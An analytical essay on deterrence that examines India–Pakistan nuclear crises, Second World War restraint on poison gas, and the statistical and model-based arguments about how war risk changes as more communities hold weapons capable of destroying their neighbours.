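The two countries were fighting over a road and some mountains, and neither country's survival was in question. Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would use "any weapon in our arsenal", but a spokesman denied two days later that he had meant nuclear weapons. Foreign pressure also helped end the war. When Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington for support, President Bill Clinton told him to withdraw.

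Waltz's side sees Kargil as a case of two nuclear states fighting but keeping the war small. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly argues that India held back mainly because it feared Pakistan's arsenal. S. Paul Kapur instead cites the Indian army chief of the time, who said that political leaders kept troops behind the Line of Control to win international support. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, compare the two readings and conclude that the available evidence is not enough to decide between them.

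Sagan's side can point out that Pakistan's generals decided on the operation without fully briefing the civilian government, so the politicians who would have had to answer for a nuclear war never properly weighed the risk. Bruce Riedel, a former American official, has also written that US intelligence saw signs of Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons. Pervez Musharraf, who led Pakistan's army, denied having moved any, and India denied having moved its own. Even without that disputed report, the planning of the operation fits poorly with Waltz's theory, which relies on a government that weighs losses against gains before it acts.

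### From mobilisation to air strikes

On 13 December 2001 gunmen from militant groups based in Pakistan attacked India's parliament. India demanded that Pakistan hand over the ringleaders and sent its army to the border. Pakistan sent its army too, and nearly a million soldiers faced each other. According to Yusuf and Zeb, India planned a major commando operation for January 2002 but called it off. In May an attack on an army camp at Kaluchak killed more than 30 soldiers and family members and brought war close again.

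India never attacked. Its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later recalled that officials were fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border, but doubted it would carry out the threat. This fits Waltz's claim that a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter. But other things also held India back. Its reserve formations took over a month to deploy, and by then Pakistan was ready. The United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, pressed both governments to step back. In June Musharraf, by then Pakistan's ruler, promised American envoys that he would stop militants from crossing the Line.

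India spent about $1.5 billion on the stand-off and suffered 798 casualties without fighting a battle. Analysts then discussed an Indian plan called Cold Start, under which small formations would make quick, shallow raids into Pakistan before it could respond. Indian officials said they had not adopted it, but Pakistan cited the idea to justify the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of only 70 kilometres. The Nasr is evidence against Waltz's expectation that a state with a secure retaliatory force would feel little need for more weapons.

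In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, killed 174 people in Mumbai. India again did not strike. Some people who were in Delhi at the time told Sood that Pakistan's first-use policy had deterred the government. Others said that India could not hit the group's leaders accurately enough.

A hoax made that crisis more dangerous. During the attack, Pakistan's president took a phone call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. The caller was an Al Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military took extra measures to prepare for war, and hours passed before the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was fake. If fighting had followed, it would have been a catalytic war, which is a war between two parties set off by a third. The episode supports Sagan, because Waltz's theory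 gives no reason to expect that a prisoner's phone call could put a nuclear state on alert.

India became less restrained under Narendra Modi. After militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri in 2016, his government announced that special forces had raided several sites across the Line of Control. Because Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, it did not have to retaliate.

In February 2019, less than two months before an Indian general election, a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve Indian aircraft then bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan proper. The next day Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control, and in the dogfight an Indian pilot ejected over Pakistani-held territory. Pakistan's army announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The crisis eased when Pakistan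 said it would return the pilot. Prime Minister Narendra Modi could claim that he had forced Pakistan to do so, while Pakistan could present the decision as magnanimous.

On Waltz's reading, neither government thought the dispute worth a larger war, and both took the first acceptable chance to de-escalate. Sagan's side would point to what the two governments told Washington. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote that Indian officials believed Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief said that India had moved first to deploy its weapons. Pompeo says American diplomats needed hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, and both sides may have raised the alarm to get the Americans to intervene. If so, the tactic is dangerous because the Americans could mistake a real warning for another attempt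 to draw them in.

In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by accident. No fighting followed, and Waltz's side can argue that this was because both governments were cautious. But the accident happened in peacetime. If it had happened during the air battles of 2019, Pakistani officers would have had good reason to take the missile for an attack. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents, but neither country can give advance warning of an accidental launch.

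### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Kashmir. A group with ties to Lashkar-e-Taiba claimed the attack and later backtracked. India blamed Pakistan, which called the killings a false-flag operation and asked for evidence and an international investigation. India acted on its own judgement and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which shares out the rivers Pakistan depends on. In 2002, after an Indian minister hinted at scrapping the treaty, Pakistan replied that "economic strangulation" would cross one of its nuclear thresholds. In 2025 it called the suspension an act of war but made no nuclear threat. Pakistan may not have thought that India had crossed that threshold, since suspending a treaty does not by itself stop a river.

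On 7 May India struck nine places in Pakistan, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, the country's heartland. The operation lasted 25 minutes. An Indian officer then told his Pakistani counterpart that it was over unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, which India denied. Three nights of drone and missile attacks followed. Early on 10 May India hit nine Pakistani airfields. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon, about 87 hours after the first strike.

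The limits on the fighting are clearer than the reasons for them. Neither country sent ground forces across the border, and their aircraft stayed in their own airspace. American officials at first said the conflict was none of their business, but changed their minds when they heard that Pakistan was scheduling a meeting of its nuclear command. Pakistan's defence minister later said the meeting had not taken place. President Donald Trump took credit for the ceasefire, but India insisted that the two countries had arranged it themselves.

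Waltz's followers can fairly count May 2025 as a success for his theory, since India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases and stopped within four days. Sagan's side would look at which bases India hit. India claimed that some hosted nuclear forces, though American observers and Pakistani sources disputed this. A commander who sees missiles landing near his nuclear weapons can't tell at once whether the enemy is trying to destroy them, and may fear he must use them or lose them.

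India's reprisals have also grown. In 1999 its pilots stayed behind the Line. In 2016 its soldiers crossed it on foot, in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site beyond Kashmir, and in 2025 it struck military airfields across Pakistan. After the ceasefire Modi said that he had only paused the operation, and that India would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Since 2016, each crisis that ended safely seems to have encouraged India to respond more forcefully in the next. The six safe endings since 1998 are therefore weaker evidence that a seventh crisis would end safely than they would be if India's responses had stayed the same size.

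### The stability–instability paradox

The stability–instability paradox is the idea that safety from nuclear war encourages smaller attacks. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, described it in 1965 with the Soviet Union and the United States in mind. If both sides are confident that a fight will not turn nuclear, conventional war looks less dangerous and so becomes more likely.

Snyder's version fits South Asia badly, because India has the stronger army. If both governments were sure that no fight would turn nuclear, India could answer every raid with an invasion, and Pakistan would have little reason to start a fight. A model by the political scientist Robert Powell fits better. In it, using more force improves the chance of winning a limited fight but also raises the risk of nuclear war.

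Some invented figures show how this helps the weaker side. Suppose that Pakistan would gain 10 from seizing mountain heights. Without nuclear weapons, it faces a 50% chance of an Indian invasion that would do damage of 40, an expected loss of 20, so it does not attack. Now suppose that both countries have nuclear weapons and that a nuclear war would do damage of 10,000 to each. An invasion that India values at 30 carries a 1% chance of nuclear war, an expected loss of 100, so India will not invade. A small fight over the heights carries only a 0.05% chance, an expected loss of 5, so Pakistan seizes them. If that chance were 0.2%, the expected loss would be 20 and Pakistan would be deterred again.

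The result therefore depends on small fights staying safe while large ones do not. The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that an attacker can never be sure a fight will stay under control, which would make even small attacks unattractive. In a related result, Trager (2024) uses a formal model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* to show that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Such a world would have fewer small wars, but each would be far more dangerous.

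Kargil is the standard example of the paradox, since Pakistan attacked within a year of its nuclear tests. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, a War on the Rocks article, rejects that reading. Musharraf compared the operation to India's seizure of the nearby Siachen glacier in 1984, before either country had a usable arsenal. Sood finds the comparison unconvincing, but it at least suggests a motive unrelated to nuclear weapons.

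### What the statistics can show

Researchers have tried to settle the matter by comparing many pairs of states. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) used data on every pair of states and separated wars from lesser disputes. It found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, although such pairs took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and war were more likely. These results seemed to confirm the paradox and partly supported both Waltz and Sagan.

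Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2013) then reran Rauchhaus's analysis with his own data and code. They reproduced his figures but reported that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. They also thought he had credited nuclear weapons with peace that had other causes, since most nuclear states are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway. Once they corrected the method, pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs.

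The evidence did not support the paradox either. Pairs such as India and Pakistan had fought often before they had nuclear weapons, and once Bell and Miller accounted for that history, nuclear pairs did not appear to have more low-level conflict. Their full paper, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), also finds that nuclear states get into more disputes with non-nuclear ones, apparently because their interests expand. A later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, criticizes them for pooling very different pairs. With other methods, the emboldening effect becomes less certain, but a deterrent effect remains.

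Careful people can disagree this much because they have so little to work with. Bailo and Goldsmith count the pairs for 1954 to 2010 and rate the conflict in each on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Nuclear weapons in the pair | Pairs | Years of data, all pairs added together | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

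Nuclear pairs have the highest average level of conflict, but most of the non-nuclear pairs are states like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, and some of those are allies, such as Britain and France. India and Pakistan account for 2% of the years in the nuclear group and, by a rough calculation from the averages, about a quarter of its conflict. Adding thousands of peaceful pairs does not make up for the shortage of relevant cases, which also makes Bell and Miller's failure to find a significant difference only weak evidence that none exists.

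Bailo and Goldsmith therefore used synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison for a single case. They took pairs of rivals that were not both nuclear and weighted them so that the mixture's conflict level matched India and Pakistan's before 1990, the year to which Bailo and Goldsmith date Pakistan's first usable weapon. The mixture was 57% Egypt and Israel, 32% Greece and Turkey, and 11% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. After 1990, the mixture's conflict level barely changed, while India and Pakistan's jumped.

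The jump supports the paradox, but the same method showed no increase between China and India, and conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than predicted. The Indian and Pakistani result also has two weaknesses. An insurgency in Kashmir, which Bailo and Goldsmith date to 1987, was under way before Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Their scale also gives the same fatality score to every war with at least 1,000 deaths, including Kargil and the much bloodier wars of 1965 and 1971, so it can't be used to test Waltz's prediction that wars between nuclear states would be smaller.

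The newest study, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026), includes indirect conflict, such as fighting through proxies, which earlier datasets left out. It finds that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. That matches South Asia, where every crisis after Kargil began with an attack by militants. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), which covers all international crises from 1945 to 2000, found that states facing a nuclear opponent are slower to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur. Together, the studies give modest support to the view that nuclear weapons make governments avoid the largest fights but do little to stop small ones.

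### Two neighbours and many strangers

India and Pakistan have several advantages that a world of many armed communities would lack. One is that when militants attack India, its government has a single obvious suspect. In 2025 it acted without waiting for an investigation and despite Pakistan's denials. If there were hundreds of possible sponsors, it would have to either guess or do nothing.

India and Pakistan also know a lot about each other's forces. They exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every 1 January, and did so in 2002 with their armies massed at the border. Yusuf and Zeb describe a "recessed" posture, in which each country would have to take several visible steps before it could use a nuclear weapon. These steps give the other side time to ask questions. Communities that do not know who is armed cannot exchange such lists and do not know what preparations to look for.

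Both governments also count on outside powers to intervene. American officials helped calm the crises of 1999, 2002, 2008 and 2019, and stepped in again in 2025. Sood doubts that the two countries could easily find a face-saving way out on their own. Yarvin's realms would have no higher authority to call on, and a powerful realm that offered to mediate might have its own interest in the outcome.

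Even this rivalry involves a third state, China. India also builds its forces to deter China, and Pakistan has to treat all of those forces as a possible threat. Early assessments suggest that China gave Pakistan real-time information during the fighting in May 2025. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns against applying theories built on two superpowers to a world of many nuclear rivals. South Asia already shows part of the difficulty, because India cannot arm against one neighbour without alarming the other.

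## Poison gas in the Second World War

Apart from nuclear weapons, poison gas is the best evidence that mutual threats can work. Both sides used it in the First World War, and many governments expected it to be used again in the Second. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held stocks. They bombed enemy cities and killed millions of people, yet none of them began a gas war in Europe.

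This restraint applied only to the battlefield. Germany murdered Jewish men, women and children with gas, so its leaders had no general objection to killing people that way. The most common chemical weapon was mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. Germany also had tabun and sarin, nerve agents that can kill within minutes.

### The threats of retaliation

In March 1942 the Soviet ambassador in London told Winston Churchill that Germany might use gas in its spring offensive. In a secret message, *W. Churchill to J. V. Stalin* (1942), Churchill promised that Britain would treat such an attack as if Germany had made it on Britain. He repeated the promise in public on 10 May, in *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War* (1942). He said Britain would not use gas first, but if it was satisfied that Hitler had used gas against the Russians without provocation, its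 aircraft would "carry gas warfare on the largest possible scale" to military targets across Germany.

German radio was silent for 24 hours, then said Germany would keep the pledge it had made at the start of the war, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*. Britain renewed its warning in April 1943 and added that it could now deliver much more gas.

In his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942), issued on 5 June, President Franklin Roosevelt promised retaliation "in kind and in full measure" if Japan went on using gas against China or any other ally. On 8 June 1943 he extended the threat to every Axis power, in a statement also preserved in Papers Past. The targets he named included munitions centres and seaports, according to a press report in Utah Digital Newspapers. He also said that the United States would never use gas first. Berlin radio denied that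 the Axis planned to use gas and, according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943), complained that the "Anglo-Saxons" wanted an alibi for using banned weapons themselves.

The promises not to use gas first mattered as much as the threats to retaliate, because a government that expects a gas attack whatever it does has little reason to refrain from using gas itself.

In his broadcast, Churchill also described a threat that failed. Hitler had warned that he would retaliate against British cathedrals and historic monuments if Britain went on destroying German cities. Churchill mocked the warning and promised more bombing. Each side could hit the other's cities and had threatened to do so, but neither stopped bombing. The ability to retaliate therefore cannot fully explain why the gas stayed in storage.

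### What Hitler heard about Allied gas

On 15 May 1943, a few months after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Hitler held a conference that ended with an hour on poison gas. Otto Ambros, a chemist who oversaw gas production, later described it to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. Ambros told Hitler that Germany had less than half of what the General Staff wanted for most types of gas. When Hitler asked what the other side was doing, Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could probably make more of the gas than Germany could.

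Hitler answered that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros disagreed, saying that chemists had published work on tabun as early as 1902 and that sarin appeared in patents. He told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal he was convinced that if Germany used these gases, other countries would soon copy them and produce far more.

The Allies did not know that Germany had nerve agents. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) quotes a US Army textbook, according to which nerve-agent attacks "would have been devastating". History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports the chemist Frank Dinan's claim that Ambros exaggerated what the Allies could do. Whatever his motive, Ambros's answer made an attack look more dangerous for Germany than it was. An arsenal that doesn't exist can deter as well as a real one if the attacker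 believes in it. But the Allies could not have relied on this, since they did not know they needed to deter a nerve-gas attack.

Ambros gave this account while he was on trial. HistoryNet retells a similar version from the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, but Speer also had reason to repair his reputation. Ambros testified that Hitler did not seem to want gas warfare, while Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley did. Its supporters pushed for it again in August 1944, and Ambros said that he and Speer opposed them. If Ambros was right about Hitler, the fear of retaliation may only have reinforced an existing reluctance.

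### Shortages, habits, morals and law

Military unreadiness explains part of this reluctance. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of the latest agents were not in deliverable form when the war began. Germany then won quickly without gas and ran short of raw materials. This explanation fits the early years well but fits 1945 less well, when Germany was close to defeat and still had enough gas to give it top priority for scarce transport. Readiness also depends on the enemy, because half the required stock may be plenty against a country with no gas but too little against one that will reply with more.

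ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) argues that gas does not work for modern armies, but governments during the war thought it could. In July 1944, British planners thought gas might help the Allies break through German lines if their advance stalled in Italy or France.

Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, offers a different explanation in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). He compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also condemned between the wars. Britain and Germany entered the war wanting to limit all three. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people, although Hitler had ordered restraint. By October German submarines were attacking British shipping largely without limits. The limits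 on bombing broke down in 1940, but the limits on gas lasted until the end of the war.

Legro attributes the difference to each armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. German submarine crews had trained to attack trade, and the Royal Air Force believed that bombing would break the enemy's morale. Neither side's forces liked gas. The German army wanted fast advances, and chemical munitions would have clogged its supply lines. British army officers resented civilian chemists, and the air force did not want gas to replace high explosives.

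These attitudes affected how the armies treated accidents and isolated attacks:

- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jaslo, killing several Germans. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. Their superiors conceded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen and otherwise ignored the matter.
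- At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied gas store and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him.

An army that wanted a gas war could have used any of these as an excuse. But Halder seems to have kept quiet because he feared that publicity would start one, and this sounds much like fear of retaliation. The two explanations are compatible because they concern opposite sides of the inequality. Military culture affects how much an attacker expects to gain, and retaliation determines how much he expects to lose. A threat with an expected loss of 20 will deter a general who hopes to gain 10 from gas, but not an air marshal who hopes to gain 50 from bombing. The threats over gas may have succeeded partly because armies expected to gain so little from using it.

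The political scientist Richard Price gives more weight to morality. In The American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, he traces the taboo on gas to moral campaigns that produced legal bans, a growing tradition of non-use, some lucky timing and power politics. This account fits Hitler badly but Roosevelt well. In 1937 Roosevelt told Congress that he hoped to see the army's chemical warfare service abolished, as Papers Past's *Chemicals in War* reports.

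*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* draws on a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using gas against Japan, with 24% wanting to use it first and 67% wanting it for retaliation. Most therefore accepted a rule against using gas first, but few objected to using it in retaliation. Such attitudes strengthen deterrence because they make both the promise of restraint and the threat of retaliation believable.

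The Geneva Protocol of 1925 made the rule against first use a treaty obligation. It left countries free to make and store gas, and it had no enforcer, so it was not a global restriction in the sense used here. When the war began, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect it. The treaty set a limit that both sides could recognise, since a ban on all gas is easier to observe than a limit on the amount used. But Britain and Germany had also reaffirmed the rules on submarine warfare in 1936, and those failed within weeks of the war starting. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia despite having ratified the Geneva Protocol.

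### Ethiopia and China

The clearest evidence for deterrence comes from governments that used gas against one enemy but not another. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024) notes that Italy used it against the Ethiopians in 1936. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Italy did not use gas against Britain, which had its own, when the two countries fought from 1940.

Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* dates Japan's first use of gas there to just after the invasion of July 1937. Japanese forces wanted to test the weapon and gain experience for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Many field commanders objected because they found gas demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance was so strong that Japanese forces were using gas routinely. On 13 May 1939, Imperial Headquarters ordered units to use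 "special material yellow", its code name for mustard gas or lewisite, a similar agent, and to study how well it worked.

In October 1941 Chinese troops broke through the Japanese defences around Ichang. The Japanese fired gas shells at them, and two Japanese historians conclude that the defenders would otherwise have suffered a disastrous defeat. The episode counts against the view that gas was useless. Military culture does not explain it well either, since Japanese commanders at first had the kind of distaste for gas that Legro finds in Europe, but overcame it when they needed to.

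Japanese forces were more careful about using gas when facing the Americans. The blog Chicago Boyz reproduces a wartime intelligence report on captured orders from July 1944, addressed to troops around Leyte in the Philippines. The orders forbade using gas without special permission, and said that because the Allies were ready for chemical warfare, the Japanese must give them no excuse to retaliate.

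The contrast is still an imperfect test, because armies without gas usually also lack good masks and protective clothing, so gas does them more harm. Japan may therefore have been deterred from using gas on the Americans partly by denial, since it would have gained less against well-equipped troops. The captured orders show that fear of punishment also mattered, but not how much each contributed.

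China's powerful allies did little for the victims of Japan's gas attacks, and the United States never retaliated. By November 1941 American intelligence had concluded that Japan would use gas whenever it seemed necessary or advantageous, and had sent its report to the president. In July 1942, a month after Roosevelt's public warning, the Chinese ambassador in London sent an appeal to the Allied governments on the Pacific War Council, which ignored it. According to TimeGhost's *Poison gas* (1943), a transcript of a wartime newspaper, Roosevelt said in March 1943 that he was checking reports that Japan was using gas in China again.

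Britain had practical reasons not to respond to the use of gas against others. In 1940 it heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and the British commander in the Middle East suggested threatening Italy. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and feared that a bluff would make Britain look afraid of gas. In 1942 the army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because British retaliation might have led Japan to use gas in India. Legro adds that British chiefs still rejected the evidence of Japanese gas use in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

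Mutual deterrence protected countries that could retaliate with gas and left others exposed. It could even make their position worse, as when Japan's gas weapons discouraged Britain from punishing Japanese attacks on China. A weak community in Yarvin's Patchwork would face the same problem if its neighbours feared an attacker's weapons more than they valued the community's safety.

### The disaster at Bari

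The Allies carried gas across Europe so that they could retaliate quickly. In December 1943 the American supply ship *John Harvey* was in the harbour at Bari, Italy, with 2,000 100-pound mustard bombs when a German air raid hit it. Mustard gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were already in the water, and clouds of it drifted over the town. According to Legro, about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, and the contaminated water and air caused many of the deaths.

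The Allies hid the cause by allowing doctors to describe the chemical injuries only in general terms and by censoring mail and news from military bases. When they realized they could not keep the secret, they prepared a statement that called the accident a calculated risk and said they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

The gas release at Bari was an accident rather than a German gas attack, so no threat of retaliation could have prevented it. The Allies had accepted the risk of such an accident on behalf of the townspeople. In April 1945, a second accident contaminated the area for twenty kilometres around a German chemical depot. Any account of the harm caused by deterrence should include these losses, although they were small compared with those that a gas war might have caused.

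### Why gas suited mutual threats

Gas met most of the six conditions for deterrence because of how it behaves. It drifts with the wind, but it thins out rather than multiplying as a self-replicating agent would. An army can stop using it when the other side gives way. At the time, an attacker had to fire it from nearby or drop it from an aircraft, so a victim on an open battlefield could usually tell who was responsible. Both sides kept gas in many places and could deliver it with ordinary guns and bombers, which made a disarming first strike impractical. Even a severe attack would have left governments and armies able to respond.

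Identifying a suspected attacker was easier than proving that it had used gas. In 1937 an American officer and two naval doctors examined suspected mustard gas victims from the fighting around Shanghai, but ten days had passed, and one of the doctors said the victims might have had scabies. In 1942 British chiefs worried that they had promised to retaliate for gas attacks on Russia but had no way to check Soviet reports. Acting on a false report could have drawn Britain into a gas war that Germany had not started.

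Deterrence depends on attackers having something to lose, and this condition was weakest in 1945, when Hitler faced total defeat. The historian Frederic Brown, whom Legro cites, suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the very end of the war, and that officers and officials did not carry them out. If so, the threat of retaliation no longer deterred Hitler, and his subordinates prevented the attacks by disobeying him.

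## From nine nuclear states to many armed communities

India and Pakistan watch each other closely, and in the Second World War each government that had gas had a fair idea which of its enemies could retaliate with it. A world of self-governing communities might have fifty or two hundred members able to destroy their neighbours, and Yarvin's Patchwork would have tens of thousands. No such order has existed, so arguments about it rest on models, arithmetic and a few analogies.

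### The unit veto system

In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the political scientist Morton Kaplan described six models of how a world of states might work. The economist Kenneth Boulding summarised and criticised them in a review, *Theoretical systems and political realities* (1958). Five of the models form a rough sequence: a balance of power among six or seven states of similar size, two kinds of division into rival blocs, a universal organisation strong enough to prevent war between states that still govern themselves (much like Alexander's UniGov), and a single world state.

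In Kaplan's sixth model, the unit veto system, even the smallest and weakest actor has weapons that can destroy any other actor before the other can destroy it. Boulding thought Kaplan had in mind hydrogen bombs in the hands of the smallest nations. No such system had ever existed between states, but Boulding saw a parallel in the American Wild West, where so many people carried a Colt revolver that they called it the "equalizer".

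Such a world would be tense. Under a balance of power, a state that fears its neighbour can look for allies, and a large enough alliance can usually protect its members. In a unit veto system, an alliance of forty-nine communities cannot stop the fiftieth from destroying one of them. Size and wealth offer no protection either. Each community survives only as long as every other chooses to leave it alone. A common enforcer would be just as vulnerable, because any community it tried to coerce could destroy it.

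How dangerous this is depends on whether the victim can still shoot back, which Boulding's definition doesn't specify. When two men have revolvers, the one who draws first usually lives, so each has a reason to draw early. If every community had a second-strike capability, that reason would disappear and a unit veto system would be much safer, but small communities would find this hard to achieve. Waltz's weak states could hide missiles across a whole country, while a settlement of a few square miles has fewer hiding places.

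In *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, Kaplan (1961) wrote that his models leave out most of what drives real events and match reality only at a high level of abstraction. He did not intend them as forecasts. He also argued that international politics is harder to predict than a market. Economists can ignore a badly run firm because it soon disappears, but there are so few important states that one government's decision can change the whole system.

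In a world of hundreds of communities, each with a veto weapon, individual blunders would not average out as they do in a market. A market can withstand foolish firms because no single firm can do much damage, but any member of a unit veto system can.

Boulding's main complaint was that Kaplan never asked what determines the size of states. Boulding argued that small states become harder to defend as it becomes easier to carry destruction over long distances, and that perhaps only a world state was still viable. So far no world state has formed, and the number of states has grown. Kaplan counted about a hundred nations in 1961, and the United Nations now has 193 members. But nearly all of them lack nuclear weapons, so their survival is weak evidence about a world in which everyone has them.

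### The case that more holders means less war

Waltz welcomed a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to some states. A bolder version of his argument is that everyone should be armed. On this view, the danger between two sides is greatest when only one has the weapon, because that side can attack or bully the other without fear of a reply in kind, as Italy did with gas in Ethiopia. Arming the weaker side would therefore reduce the danger.

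Suppose there are 50 communities and k of them are armed. Exactly one community is armed in k × (50 − k) of the pairs, and both are armed in k × (k − 1) ÷ 2.

| Armed communities | Unequal pairs | Pairs with both armed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 369 | 36 |
| 25 | 625 | 300 |
| 50 | 0 | 1,225 |

If deterrence never fails between armed communities, all the danger comes from pairs in which only one side is armed. Arming a few more communities then makes the world more dangerous, but arming all of them makes it safe. This would justify helping the last few unarmed communities get the weapon, and would explain why a world with only some communities armed looks so frightening.

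The conclusion changes if deterrence can fail. Arming all fifty communities instead of nine removes 369 unequal pairs and adds 1,189 armed ones. If all wars are equally bad, this reduces danger only when an unequal pair is more than 3.2 times as likely to go to war as an armed pair. With 200 communities, that threshold rises to about 11.6, because the number of armed pairs grows much faster than the number of unequal pairs they replace. A war between two armed communities is also worse, since it may destroy both. The transition is risky too, because when 25 of the fifty are armed, there are more unequal pairs and more armed pairs than when nine are. A global restriction aims for a world where nobody is armed, which has neither kind of pair.

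Accidents further weaken the case for arming everyone, because deterrence can prevent only wars that somebody chooses to start. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident with its weapon each year, the chance of at least one accident is 0.09% a year with nine holders, 0.5% with fifty and 2% with two hundred.

Deterrence also assumes that leaders weigh the costs sensibly. Cimbala gives the First World War as a counterexample. The weapons of 1914 favoured defenders and meant that a war would be long and ruinous, which should have deterred everyone. Instead, leaders convinced themselves that they could keep the war short by mobilising quickly and attacking promptly, and they went on fighting for years after events had proved them wrong.

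#### Help from bystanders

More holders could also strengthen deterrence, because more of them might retaliate on a victim's behalf. Suppose each armed bystander has an independent 2% chance of doing so. With nine holders there are seven bystanders, and the chance that at least one retaliates is 13%. With fifty holders it is 62%, and with two hundred it is 98%. A community whose own weapons might not survive an attack could then rely on the number of bystanders to deter the attacker.

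The 2% is the weak point, because any bystander that retaliates invites its own destruction, and the more bystanders there are, the more each can hope that another will take the risk. Japan used gas in China for years, and China's allies did not retaliate, though they had large stocks of gas. If each bystander's willingness to retaliate falls as fast as the number of bystanders rises, the victim gains nothing from having more of them.

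Communities could instead pool their forces and agree in advance on a rule for using them. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies coalitions that own a deterrent together and must choose such a rule. An easily triggered rule makes retaliation credible but also makes the coalition more likely to respond to a false alarm. The paper examines this trade-off for a coalition of four members, and a simple example shows how large it can be. Suppose each member, judging independently, recognises a real attack 80% of the time and mistakes a harmless incident for an attack 5% of the time.

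| Votes needed to retaliate | Chance of answering a real attack | Chance of answering a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 81.9% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 41.0% | 0.0006% |

Requiring two or three votes looks far better than letting any member act alone, but much of the improvement depends on assuming that members make mistakes independently. If all four rely on the same faulty radar, they will all make the same mistake and voting will not help.

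A unit veto system works like the first row, because each holder can fire without anyone's permission. Even if each holder were far more careful than the members of this coalition, with only a 0.1% chance of attacking after a given false alarm, the chance that at least one would attack would be 5% with fifty holders and 18% with two hundred. A coalition can reduce this risk by taking the weapons away from its members, but this creates a common authority over force, which Yarvin wanted to avoid.

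### Counting the pairs

Any two armed communities can quarrel, so the number of pairs that must stay at peace grows roughly with the square of the number of communities. With n communities, there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The figures below assume that deterrence between each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, independently of the other pairs.

| Holders | Pairs | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Chance in a century |
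|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 18% | almost 100% |

For two hundred holders to be as safe as nine, each pair's chance of failure would have to be about 550 times lower, or 1 in 55 million a year.

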